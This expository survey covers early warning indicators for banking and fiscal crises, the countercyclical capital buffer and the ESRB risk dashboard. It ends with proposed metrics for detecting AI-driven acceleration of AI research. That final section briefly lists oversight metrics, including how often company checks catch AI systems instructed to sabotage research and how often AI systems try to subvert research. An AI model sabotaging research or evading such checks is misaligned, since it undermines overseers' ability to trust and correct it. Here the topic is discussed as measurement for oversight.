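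*In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013) suggests that the definition of the crisis may explain part of Rose and Spiegel's result. Their measure of how badly a country suffered combined its GDP, stock market, credit rating and exchange rate, which can fall for different reasons. A country that exports machinery may lose output because its customers stop buying, while its currency keeps its value. A single set of indicators is unlikely to explain such a mixture of events.

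He tested this with a narrower definition. In 1999 he and Mulder had published a model of currency crises with three indicators: the current account balance, the overvaluation of the exchange rate, and short-term debt relative to reserves. He used the unchanged model to predict the pressure on the currencies of emerging economies and new European Union members between September and December 2008. The countries with high short-term debt, large current account deficits or sharp appreciation beforehand did come under the most pressure. The model badly underestimated the pressure on Malaysia, and it overestimated the pressure on Turkey and Hungary.

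This meets Berg and Pattillo's strict standard for an out-of-sample test, because the model was nine years old when Lehman Brothers failed. But Bussière was testing his own model, and he chose it after the crisis from the many already published. He also asked a different question from Rose and Spiegel. A finance ministry in an emerging economy could have learned from the model that its currency was vulnerable to a shock, but not that American mortgage lending was about to cause one.

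Choices about the sample matter just as much for banking crises. Beutel and colleagues report that a simple model could have predicted the 2008 crisis for many countries, but they left out crises that came entirely from abroad, arguing that a model of domestic conditions can't predict them. Rose and Spiegel's sample of 107 countries included many whose troubles began elsewhere. When Beutel and colleagues replaced their European list of crises with Laeven and Valencia's, the results changed more than in any of their other checks, and most of their models did worse. Part of the reason was that the models had been trained on earlier data with few pre-crisis periods, while 68% of the periods in the new test were pre-crisis.

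### Credit alone or with other indicators

Behn and colleagues asked whether other indicators could improve on the credit gap as a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer. They used quarterly data for 23 European Union countries from 1982 to 2012 and tried to identify the period from 12 to 7 quarters before a banking crisis, which would give authorities time to announce the buffer and banks time to comply.

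The credit gap was the best of the domestic credit indicators, with a relative usefulness of 0.26. Combining it with credit growth in a regression lowered this to 0.24. A larger model that added global credit, house and share prices, GDP growth and inflation reached 0.60, with an AUROC of 0.865. House prices were especially promising because their growth typically peaked about three years before a crisis, whereas the credit gap kept rising until about a year after the crisis had begun.

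These results all come from the same crises that Behn and colleagues used to estimate the models, and the larger model covers fewer quarters, so part of the improvement may not be real. The credit gap's effect also depended on the sample. It was not statistically significant in one model, but it was when they estimated the same model on the smaller sample.

Global credit did better than domestic credit at predicting crises, but it has the same value in every country at any given time, and most of the countries had a crisis that began in 2008. One high reading before 2008 therefore counts as a correct signal in each of those countries. Behn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that danger really did spread across borders in 2008. That single case can't establish how often global credit gives false alarms.

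For their out-of-sample test, they removed countries with crises before 2007, estimated the model on the rest and checked whether it signalled the crises in the countries they had left out. It gave signals for Finland and Sweden from the second quarter of 1988, 11 and 9 quarters before their crises, and for Italy 11 quarters ahead. Because the model was estimated largely on the 2008 crisis and then applied to the 1990s, the test is good evidence that banking crises resemble each other across decades, but it does not show that anyone could have made these forecasts at the time.

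Results from Beutel and colleagues help explain why several indicators can be much more informative than one. They used a logit model, which adds up the indicators with weights and turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Each *x* is an indicator, measured in standard deviations from its average, and each *β* is its weight. In the estimated model, a country where every indicator is average has a 6% chance of being 5 to 12 quarters from the start of a banking crisis. If its credit gap is two standard deviations above average and nothing else is unusual, the probability rises to 15%. If house prices and investment are also two standard deviations above average and the current account is two below, the probability is 80%. Countries almost never reach such readings on every important indicator at once, and the model never gave a probability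 above 90%.

### Simple models and machine learning

Machine learning methods can detect patterns that a logit model can't, such as an indicator that matters only when another is high. Beutel and colleagues compared four of these methods with a logit model on 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. A decision tree sorts periods by a series of yes-or-no questions about the indicators, and a random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The nearest-neighbours method finds the past periods most similar to the present one. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates pre-crisis from calm periods.

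Their test began in the third quarter of 2005. For each quarter until the end of 2016, they re-estimated every model using only what a forecaster could have known at the time, so a forecast for early 2006 relied on observations up to early 2003. The table gives relative usefulness at *θ* = 0.5 with all ten indicators.

| Method | In-sample, 1970–2016 | Out-of-sample, 2005–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.605 |
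| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.955 | −0.062 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 |

The random forest separated past crises from calm periods almost perfectly, but on new data it did no better than a forecast that ignored the indicators. The logit model fit the past data worst but gave by far the best forecasts. Flexible methods can fit every detail of 22 crises, including ones that will never recur. Beutel and colleagues tried to prevent this by tuning each method on data from before the test, but the problem remained.

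A nearly perfect fit should have been a warning. Suppose that half of all periods have an 80% chance of leading to a crisis and the other half a 20% chance. Someone who knew these probabilities exactly would still miss 20% of pre-crisis periods and give a false alarm in 20% of calm ones, for a relative usefulness of 0.6. A model that scored higher on past data would have fitted chance events. Similarly, Boissay, Collard and Smets simulated an economy with credit booms and crises, and missed about a third of the crises even when they used the economy's true crisis probabilities.

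The logit model's advantage was smaller with fewer indicators. Using only credit and asset prices, it scored 0.368 and the random forest 0.246. With only general economic indicators such as growth and inflation, every method did worse than no model. The logit model's score of 0.605 is probably too high. A model should not normally do better on new data than on the data it was fitted to, and the test period mostly contained crises that followed domestic booms in credit and housing, which suited this model. The finding that complex methods overfit is more reliable than the logit model's exact score.

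The amount of history matters too. When Beutel and colleagues left out the 1970s, the logit model's forecasts became worse. They accept that there are good arguments for including the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, but they did not use it because the figures start in 1980 at the earliest. They would have lost five of their 13 crises from before 2007.

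### Why other studies favour machine learning

Several other researchers have found that machine learning does better. Alessi and Detken reported an AUROC of 0.94 for a random forest, against 0.84 and 0.93 for two logit models. They used cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. This works well when observations are independent, but financial crises cluster. A model fitted to data that include Spain in 2009 can predict fairly well what happened in Portugal that year. Hellwig gives this example and credits Bluwstein and colleagues with showing that such splits bias the results, though Bluwstein and colleagues also found that machine learning outperformed logit models. Holopainen and Sarlin ran a proper out-of-sample test and their results still favoured machine learning, but more than 95% of their pre-crisis periods fell in the test period,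 so their models had very few crises to learn from at the start.

Casabianca, Catalano and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach to rank the determinants of banking crises*, report the most striking advantage for machine learning. They used annual data from 100 countries between 1970 and 2017, covering 142 crises, and tried to identify the three years before each crisis. Their method, AdaBoost, grows decision trees one after another and gives extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. For advanced economies from 2006 to 2017, its AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.481 for the logit model, which is slightly worse than guessing.

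Casabianca and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from Beutel and colleagues', including their use of global indicators and a different algorithm. AdaBoost still performed better when they limited the comparison to the same 15 countries. However, their test seems to give the models information that no forecaster had at the time. They explain that AdaBoost predicted many crises correctly in 2006 and 2007 because its training data by then included 2005. But in 2006 nobody knew that 2005 had been a pre-crisis year, since the crises began in 2007 and 2008. Beutel and colleagues withheld the most recent years from the training data, but Casabianca and colleagues do not mention doing so.

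This would help AdaBoost a great deal, because the two indicators it relied on most in the later years, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds and world economic growth, have the same value for every country. Once the model had learned that the conditions of 2005 preceded a crisis in some countries, it could give signals for most of the others in 2006 and 2007. The test for advanced economies contains only 36 pre-crisis observations, and most of them come from this one episode.

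The logit model was given the same information, so its failure needs another explanation. It may have done badly partly because of how Casabianca and colleagues measured credit. They removed the trend with a smoothing parameter of 6.25 on annual data, which is equivalent to the business-cycle setting of 1,600 on quarterly data. The BIS uses a far higher value, 400,000. With such a low parameter, the trend follows a long credit boom closely, so removing it also removes much of the slow build-up of debt that makes credit a useful indicator.

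Their results for emerging economies also show that when crises are rare, a model with a high AUROC can still give mostly false alarms. AdaBoost's AUROC was 0.822, with a hit rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. But only 10 of the 668 test observations preceded a crisis. At those rates, the model would give about seven correct signals and 59 false ones, so about one signal in ten would be correct.

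### A rule of thumb for fiscal crises

Most of these studies compare a model with never acting or always acting. Hellwig used a harder benchmark in his study of fiscal crises, in which a government defaults, needs a large rescue, loses access to lenders or lets inflation erode its debts. His data cover 418 such crises in 188 countries from 1980 to 2016. The benchmark is a rule of thumb that averages how often the country has entered a crisis in the past and how often all countries have. It uses no current economic data.

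He used a logit model with ten indicators recommended by earlier research to estimate the probability of a crisis within two years in advanced and emerging economies. The model's AUROC was 0.756 on the data used to estimate it, but 0.697 on forecasts made in advance for 2001 to 2015, compared with 0.745 for the rule of thumb over the same years. A single decision tree fell further, from 0.822 to 0.694. The differences between the two models and the rule of thumb are not statistically significant on this measure, but the results give no evidence that the models' economic data added anything. In low-income countries, the logit model scored 0.553 and the rule of thumb 0.628.

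Machine learning did help here. With the same ten indicators, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.772 in advanced and emerging economies. When Hellwig trained it on 748 series from all countries together, filling gaps in the data with typical values, its AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.744 for the rule of thumb on the same expanded test. The gain was much smaller for low-income countries, at 0.705 compared with 0.695.

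The larger number of fiscal crises is probably one reason why a random forest succeeded on them and failed on banking crises. Beutel and colleagues had 22 crises, about half of them in the test period. Hellwig had hundreds, spread over many countries and decades, so a pattern that existed by chance in a few of them was less likely to mislead the model. When he filled the gaps in the data, the logit model for advanced and emerging economies gained about 44% more observations, and its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.714. Researchers can't collect many more observations of events as rare as systemic banking crises in rich countries.

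A measure of the country's own crisis history, which is the rule of thumb in another form, was among the three most important predictors of fiscal crises for each of the machine learning methods, as was income per person. Government deficits were not in the top 30 for the random forest, and public debt mattered only if the government owed it to foreigners. Much of the model's skill therefore comes from identifying which countries are prone to crises. That is useful to a lender choosing between countries, but less useful to a government that wants to know whether its own risk has changed.

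### The strongest case for predictability

Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen made the strongest case that crises are predictable in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022). Using data from around the world since the Second World War, they combined just two indicators, growth in credit and growth in asset prices over the previous three years. When both had grown rapidly, either among businesses or among households, the probability of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither had grown unusually fast. They conclude that governments should restrain such booms early.

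Their result fits Borio and Lowe's finding that the credit gap gave far fewer false alarms when share prices were also well above trend, and the importance of house prices in Behn and colleagues' work. It also means that about 60% of these booms did not lead to a crisis within three years. Berg and Pattillo's 25% cut-off had a similar precision, 37%, but the base rate was 27%, so a signal there was much less informative to policymakers.

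Whether 40% is high enough to act on depends on the costs. If action would prevent the crisis, it is worthwhile when *p*, the probability of a crisis, times the cost of the crisis exceeds (1 − *p*) times the cost of acting needlessly. At 40%, the crisis has to cost only 1.5 times as much as needless action, but at 7% it has to cost 13 times as much. Since a banking crisis typically costs a double-digit percentage of GDP, a government could reasonably ask banks for more capital in response to such a signal, even though most such signals would be false alarms.

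## 2010–2026: capital buffers, the ESRB risk dashboard and the use of judgement

In December 2010, while economists still disagreed about the best early warning model, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gave regulators a formula that converts a country's credit gap into an amount of extra capital for its banks. *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the formula and explains why authorities should not apply it automatically.

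### From a credit gap to an amount of capital

The formula gives no buffer up to a credit gap of 2 percentage points and the maximum buffer, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, from 10 points upwards. Between the two, the buffer rises in a straight line. Risk-weighted assets are the total of a bank's loans and other assets, with more weight on the risky ones. If *g* is the credit gap, the buffer in per cent is

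$$B(g)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g\le 2\\[4pt] 2.5\times\dfrac{g-2}{8} & \text{if } 2<g<10\\[4pt] 2.5 & \text{if } g\ge 10\end{cases}$$

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the thresholds, so the formula gives 2.5 × 4/8 = 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €2.5 billion of capital.

Raising the buffer in a straight line with the gap fits the evidence better than using a single threshold would. Berg and Pattillo had found little sign that crossing any particular threshold matters much. With a straight line, a small error in the gap also changes the buffer only slightly, but errors can be large. Edge and Meisenzahl found that revisions to the American gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Between the two thresholds, each point of the gap changes the buffer by about 0.3 percentage points, so an error of 4.7 points would change it by nearly 1.5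 percentage points, more than half the maximum.

The thresholds are the same in every country, which makes the formula stricter for countries that already borrow a lot. Credit has to be only 5% above trend to reach the upper threshold if the trend is 200% of GDP, but 25% above if the trend is 40% of GDP. The Basel Committee acknowledges this difference but found that common thresholds worked about equally well across countries.

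It chose the credit gap after researchers compared it with a range of other indicators. House and share prices also rose above trend before crises, but they tended to fall long before banks got into trouble, so a regulator following them would have released the buffer too early. Low loan losses were not useful because they are similar in ordinary and dangerous expansions. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, worked well around 2008, but a regulator using them in the United States would have required a larger build-up of capital around the 2001 recession than before the 2008 crisis.

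The formula counts credit from every source, including bonds and foreign lenders. Banks can suffer from a boom that others financed, and a narrower measure would encourage lenders to shift their business into forms of credit it left out.

### Guided discretion

Each authority must regularly calculate and publish the formula's figure, but it may set a higher or lower buffer. Regulators call this guided discretion. A credit gap above 2 points does not oblige an authority to raise the buffer, so the formula is not a trigger, even though Aldasoro and colleagues call the gap a "trigger variable". Guided discretion is still stricter than a dashboard, because the authority must publicly explain what information it used and how, including when it sets aside a high figure.

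The Basel Committee gives the example that an authority should overrule the formula when the credit ratio rises because GDP has fallen. If a country's credit is 150% of GDP and GDP falls by 5%, the ratio rises to about 158% without any new lending. The formula might then call for more capital during a recession, when banks can least afford it. The Committee also warns that the trend is purely statistical and captures turning points badly. It tells authorities to check the gap between the ratio and its trend against other evidence, such as asset prices, surveys of lending conditions and borrowers' ability to repay.

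Judgement matters even more when regulators release the buffer. They announce an increase up to a year ahead, but a reduction takes effect at once. Credit can keep growing after a crisis has begun, so regulators who waited for the gap to fall might release the capital too late. The Committee therefore recommends a prompt release when banks begin to lose money or markets show severe stress. It also suggests telling banks how long the release should last, since a bank that expects to refill the buffer within months may hesitate to use it.

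Foreign banks must hold the same buffer against their lending in the country, up to 2.5%. Otherwise they could undercut domestic banks and keep the boom going. An authority may set a higher buffer, but other countries need not apply the excess over 2.5% to their own banks.

Discretion makes sense when an indicator is often wrong, but it also makes it easy to put off unpopular decisions. Regulators call this tendency inaction bias. An authority can keep delaying as long as it keeps explaining why.

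### Small buffers at the end of 2019

By the end of 2019, authorities had been able to use the countercyclical capital buffer for several years but had built up very little of it. Across the EU, it averaged 0.3% of risk-weighted assets, out of 4.0% for all capital buffers combined, and most member states had set it low or at zero. These figures come from *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole.

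The formula also gives a buffer of zero when the gap is small, so a zero buffer does not prove that an authority overruled the formula. Gaps may well have been small in countries where the boom before 2008 had pushed up the trend. The low average is therefore weak evidence of how often authorities followed the formula, and individual countries' decisions are more informative.

Estonia's buffer stayed at zero from its introduction in 2016 until after the pandemic. For more than ten years up to 2021, the debt of Estonian households and companies had not grown persistently faster than the economy. Estonia thus seems to have set its buffer roughly as a credit indicator would have implied.

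Lithuania's central bank, by contrast, decided on a buffer of 1% in 2017 although it had found no credit imbalances. The credit gap conflicted with other measures of the credit market, and the bank did not want to wait until it knew which was right. Denmark changed its approach in the same year because its original framework relied largely on credit indicators, which rise late in a boom. The Danish authorities feared that these might signal too late for banks to build up capital.

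In some countries, national law gave authorities less freedom than the Basel guidance intended, making an indicator that the Basel Committee had offered as a starting point closer to a precondition. Three countries told the ECB and ESRB that their law ties the buffer to credit indicators, which makes it hard to act on anything else. Spain's authorities also faced legal obstacles to setting a buffer without evidence of cyclical risk.

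### The ESRB's risk dashboard

The buffer guide uses one indicator, whereas the 12 June 2026 issue of the ESRB's risk dashboard has 71 numbered indicators in eight groups (ESRB, 2026).

| Group | Number of indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interlinkages and composite measures | 10 | Composite indicator of systemic stress |
| Macro risk | 11 | Credit gap |
| Credit risk | 14 | Over- or undervaluation of house prices |
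| Funding and liquidity | 9 | Banks' loans relative to deposits |
| Market risk | 6 | Share prices relative to earnings |
| Profitability and solvency | 5 | Banks' return on equity |
| Structural risk | 7 | Size of the banking sector relative to GDP |
| Central counterparties | 9 | Resources set aside for a member's default |

Central counterparties are firms that stand between the buyer and the seller in a financial trade and bear the loss if either fails to pay.

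The ESRB states on the dashboard's first page that it is "not an early-warning system" and tells users not to draw mechanical conclusions from it. With so many indicators, some will always look alarming. If an analyst treated any reading in the worst tenth of an indicator's history as a signal, about seven of the 71 indicators would give one in an average quarter even if nothing were wrong. For some indicators, it is also unclear which direction is bad. The dashboard includes banks' lending margins, for example, and the first signals models had to allow for the fact that a similar measure can either widen or narrow before a crisis.

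The ESRB uses judgement to decide which risks matter most. In March 2026 it sorted them into three levels of severity. It put a sharp fall in financial markets at the highest level because of the war in the Middle East and high share prices, and noted that American share indices depend heavily on companies connected with AI. The ESRB also has a method for judging whether a country's policy is tight enough for the risks it faces. Because the method relies on past data, the ESRB wants it to inform discussion rather than serve as a mechanical rule.

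### An indicator of stress that has already begun

The dashboard opens with the composite indicator of systemic stress, which people can easily mistake for a forecast. Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca's original 2012 design used 15 measures, three from each of five parts of the financial system: the money, bond, stock and foreign exchange markets, and banks and other financial intermediaries. Most record how sharply prices are moving, how far they have fallen or how much extra interest lenders demand.

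These measures come in different units, so Holló and his colleagues replaced each reading with its rank among past readings, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged the three ranks in each part of the system to get five sub-indices and combined them as follows:

$$\text{CISS}_t=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(w_i s_{i,t})(w_j s_{j,t})\,\rho_{ij,t}$$

Here *s* is a sub-index, *w* is its weight, and *ρ* is the recent correlation between two sub-indices. The correlations make the composite rise most when every market is in trouble at the same time. This matters because trouble in one market may stay there, whereas trouble in all of them can cut off credit to the whole economy. Suppose, for simplicity, that all five weights are 0.2 and all five sub-indices are 0.8. The composite is then 0.64 if the sub-indices have been perfectly correlated, but only 0.13 if they have been uncorrelated.

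The composite uses current market data, so it measures present stress. In a credit boom, prices fluctuate little and lenders charge little extra interest for risk, which keeps the composite low while the credit gap grows. Interest rates on loans to Asian borrowers were similarly low before the 1997 crisis. A low reading is therefore not evidence that the next two years will be safe.

A regulator who waits for a measure of present stress to rise will be too late to build up capital, but the measure could help the regulator judge when banks need that capital released. Even for this decision, the Basel Committee advises against relying on market measures alone, because credit spreads can rise for reasons unrelated to the health of banks.

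### Warnings and recommendations

The ESRB can also issue warnings and recommendations, whatever its dashboard shows. It can't force authorities to follow a recommendation, but those that receive one must report what they have done or justify doing nothing.

It used this power in September 2025 for a new kind of stablecoin. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Since mid-2024, some companies in the EU had been issuing them jointly with companies outside it. The partners presented their tokens as interchangeable but held the money backing them in different countries. EU law protects holders better, so in a panic holders would probably ask the European partner to repay them first, and its reserves might run out. Foreign authorities could then stop the other partner from sending money to help.

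The ESRB recommended that the European Commission treat these schemes as not permitted under existing law. If the Commission does not, the ESRB wants it and other authorities to introduce safeguards, most by the end of 2026 and the rest by the end of 2027. It is too early to judge whether they will. The ESRB based its recommendation on an analysis of how the schemes could fail. An early warning model could not have produced the recommendation, because the schemes were barely a year old and had no history of crises from which to set a threshold.

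In an earlier recommendation, from 2022, the ESRB asked the Commission to consider tools that would apply to everyone who lends against commercial property, such as offices and shops, and to propose them if needed. More than three years later, the EU still had no common framework for limiting how much debt borrowers in this market could take on, although the ESRB had drawn up three possible limits for the Commission. Recipients must reply to a recommendation, which makes it harder to ignore but does not ensure quick action.

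### The pandemic of 2020

In early 2020 the pandemic threatened banks in nearly every country, whether the country's credit gap was high or low. The gap gave no warning, but it was not designed to predict such a shock, so this differed from the kind of failure Borio and Drehmann found when they tested their indicators on 2008. The pandemic still showed the danger of building up capital only when credit indicators signal a need for it.

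European regulators eased capital rules so that banks could absorb losses and keep lending. According to the ECB and ESRB, these measures freed €140 billion in the euro area. Only €12 billion of this came from countercyclical buffers, because regulators had little countercyclical capital to release.

Banks may in principle draw on their other buffers in a crisis, but regulators worry that they won't, for fear of crossing a regulatory threshold. Even a formal release may free less capital than it appears to. *ECB and ESRB joint report on buffer usability* (A&O Shearman, 2026) reports that banks can count the same capital towards several requirements, which can limit how much of a buffer they can use.

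The Netherlands responded by changing the type of capital it required. Before the pandemic, its three largest banks had to hold a 3% buffer against lasting risks to the financial system. The Dutch central bank cut this buffer to zero during 2020 and promised to introduce a 2% countercyclical buffer once the crisis had subsided. It considered the total amount of capital about right but wanted more of it in a form it could release.

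After the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, and again in the pandemic, the Bank of England released a countercyclical buffer it had built up earlier. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) points out that the Bank could not have foreseen either event in time to build up a buffer for it.

### Buffers that do not wait for a signal

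Many authorities now set the buffer above zero in normal times, when risks are neither low nor high. They call this a positive neutral buffer. Authorities start building up the existing requirement earlier rather than adding a new one. The United Kingdom introduced the idea, and Denmark, Lithuania, Ireland and the Czech Republic adopted versions of it before the pandemic.

In January 2025, the ECB and ESRB counted 17 countries with this approach among the 30 in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The ESRB again counted 17 on 31 March 2026, when 25 countries in the area had a buffer above zero in force or announced. The Basel Committee had counted at least 17 jurisdictions in November 2024, but its list includes the United Kingdom, Australia, Hong Kong and South Africa (whose central bank had only proposed the change) and omits Denmark, Norway, Iceland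 and Portugal. Together, the two lists contain 21 jurisdictions. Most aim for a buffer between 0.5% and 2%.

Banks now hold much more of this capital than before the pandemic. From the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, euro area banks' countercyclical buffers grew by €82.4 billion, almost seven times the amount regulators released from them in 2020.

The reasons authorities gave in the ECB and ESRB survey imply that they can't rely on a timely signal. Seventeen of the 30 countries said that growing risks were hard to identify, partly because data arrive late, and that they might therefore set the buffer too low. The same number wanted to be sure of activating it in time. Fifteen wanted to raise it gradually, which lets banks build up the capital from profits without having to sell new shares. Fifteen also wanted protection from shocks unrelated to credit, such as pandemics,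 wars and natural disasters.

In most of these countries, risk indicators still guide any increase beyond the neutral level, and the ECB and ESRB report that most do not expect the neutral buffer to raise the peak level. Greece, for example, considered cyclical risks limited but raised its buffer to 0.5%, effective October 2026, to reach its neutral target. Bulgaria, by contrast, announced an increase to 2.25% from the second quarter of 2027, mainly because credit was growing strongly.

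In terms of the loss function, these authorities now always act a little and act more when the indicators worsen, instead of choosing between never acting and acting only on a signal.

This change has been harder in countries whose laws mention credit. Hong Kong amended its legislation in 2023 to remove excessive credit growth as a condition for setting a buffer. Spain's central bank described its 1% target as suitable for a "standard" level of cyclical risk rather than for "normal times", which might have suggested that there was no risk to justify a buffer. Most countries in the European survey would welcome a change in EU law that gave the credit gap and other credit indicators less prominence. Regulators had good evidence for choosing the gap in 2010, but laws that refer to it have been slow to change in light of later evidence.

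### Objections and costs

Thirteen of the 30 countries had not adopted a positive neutral buffer by January 2025, and seven of them had no plans to consider it. The disagreement is mostly about which type of buffer to use. Seven countries thought other tools, above all the systemic risk buffer, were better suited to shocks unrelated to credit. Authorities can use that buffer for any threat to the financial system that other rules don't cover. Italy chose it for this purpose, partly because it can build up the buffer without the usual 12 months' notice. Seven countries were also unsure whether EU law allowed a positive neutral buffer, and eight objected that there was no international agreement on how to use one.

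Keeping a buffer in place at all times also has continuing costs. Nine of the 23 authorities that answered the survey's questions on costs and benefits saw costs specific to the new approach, such as more complicated rules that are harder to explain to the public. Authorities also mentioned lower bank profits and less lending, and five thought this could slow economic growth. The other 14 authorities saw no difference from the costs of an ordinary countercyclical buffer.

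These answers may understate the costs because they come from regulators, many of whom had already adopted the policy, and not from banks or borrowers. Only seven countries had used a formal economic model to estimate costs and benefits. Herrera-Bravo, Pirovano and Scalone, in *The importance of being positive*, find that the economic costs are limited if authorities raise the buffer gradually and while banks are profitable. This finding would not apply to a country that introduced the buffer when its banks were weak.

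Drehmann and Yetman's figures allow a rough comparison between a constant buffer and one that depends entirely on signals. Suppose a regulator required the full 2.5% whenever the credit gap was above 6 points and nothing otherwise. With a hit rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 29%, the requirement would average 1.65% in the three years before a crisis and about 0.7% in calm times. A constant buffer of 1% would cost banks more in calm times and protect them less before a crisis caused by domestic credit. But the signal-based buffer would be zero in a third of the quarters before such crises, and the averages leave out the year that banks get to comply. They also exclude crises that come from abroad, when the constant buffer would help but the credit gap might give no signal.

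However, a small permanent buffer can't replace a good warning of a very large crisis. The Basel Committee cites the Bank of England's estimate that British banks would have needed a countercyclical buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The United Kingdom's neutral rate is now 2%. If that rate had been in place then, the Bank would still have had to see the danger early enough to add at least 1.5 percentage points.

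## 2025–2026: indicators and triggers proposed for AI acceleration

Economists can test the credit gap against lending figures that in some countries go back to 1870, but the figures available for detecting AI acceleration cover a few years at most, and many exist only inside the companies that develop AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's July 2025 workshop, found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what those companies choose to release. Researchers have since proposed better figures to collect, and Anthropic and OpenAI have started to publish some of their own.

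### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. Ten concern how much of the research AI does or how fast AI improves. For each, the table gives the reading that would suggest more automation and one reason it could mislead.

| Metric | Reading that would suggest more automation | Why it could mislead |
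|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of AI research work | Higher scores | Test answers may leak into training data |
| People, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI does best alone | Some tasks favour working alone |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Falls faster | Better data or larger training runs have the same effect |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Larger estimates | People may overrate a new tool |
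| AI's part in major research decisions | Larger part | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | Company priorities also change |
| Number of researchers | Fewer | Funding and the job market matter too |
| How the company uses its computing power | Larger share for AI agents working inside the company | Customer demand also affects the shares |
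| Computing as a share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Longer list | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The other four concern oversight. They measure how often a company's checks catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research, how often models misbehave in tests, how many AI-written outputs turn out to be defective, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.

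Chan and colleagues suggest using software that classifies on-screen activity to measure how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing AI systems and checking their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss any thinking researchers do away from their computers, and employees may object to it on privacy grounds.

The capital share of research spending is easier to collect, since companies already keep the accounts, but harder to interpret:

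$$\text{capital share}=\frac{\text{computing costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}}\times 100$$

Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to train larger models, the share rises to 86%, although AI does no more of the work. If it instead replaces half of its other costs with $0.5 billion of computing for AI agents, the share rises to 88%. The two shares are almost the same, but the company has automated work only in the second case. Chan and colleagues recommend also checking how the company uses its computing power, to show whether the extra money went to training models or running them.

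It is uncertain even whether a rise or a fall in the number of researchers should count as a warning. A company that can automate most tasks may need fewer people. But until it can automate all of them, the people who do the remaining tasks become more valuable, so it might hire more.

Test scores can give early warning, because an AI system has to be able to do the work before a company can hand the work to it. But the scores are imprecise, since most existing tests cover software engineering, and a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how close it is. Many of the other metrics lag because they count automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time these lagging metrics look alarming, much of the opportunity to intervene may have passed.

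Chan and colleagues therefore advise reading the metrics in combination. If AI systems took a larger part in major decisions while the defects in their work increased, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They propose no thresholds or weights, so their list would serve as a dashboard.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at signs visible from outside the AI companies: benchmark results, company revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. The price is a useful indicator because it should rise if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips does not keep up. Todd found hints of acceleration in several of these, but each had another possible explanation. One benchmark result, for example, was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large training run. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more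 productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### Why experts may disagree about the same figures

Participants in the CSET workshop had at least four ideas of how automation might proceed. In the most dramatic, AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and a productivity gain of 20% eventually becomes a thousandfold gain. In another, AI also does a growing share, but improvements become harder to find and progress levels off. In a third, AI never masters certain tasks, which then hold back the whole process. In a fourth, new kinds of work for people keep appearing as AI takes over the old ones, so people remain central even if progress is fast.

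The third idea is known as Amdahl's law, after a rule about computer performance. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the original working time by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If choosing research directions and waiting for experiments take up half the time, automating everything else can at most double the pace of research. The Decoder reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where AI now writes code faster than people can review it.

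The formula also shows why a measure of automation can be a poor guide to acceleration. Completing 95% of the work instantly would make research 20 times as fast, and completing 99% would make it 100 times as fast, so a four-point rise in the indicator would accompany a fivefold increase in pace. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that automating the last task that depends on people could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

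Toner and colleagues doubt that new data would give a clear warning, because people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can each explain away contrary evidence. At the time, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. The first group could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while the second could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict that models would catch up quickly once it improved. Similarly, if AI takes over more research tasks, one expert could expect it to take over the rest sooner, while another could reply that the easily defined tasks were bound to be automated first.

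The evidence may also arrive late. Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of research tasks that rises from engineering to running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and useful data on those might appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

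Secrecy makes the problem worse because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Progress could therefore speed up greatly with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the companies. Governments might still have some time to respond, since AI that excels at AI research could need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it had large effects in fields such as manufacturing or medicine. The workshop's participants disagreed about how long that delay would be.

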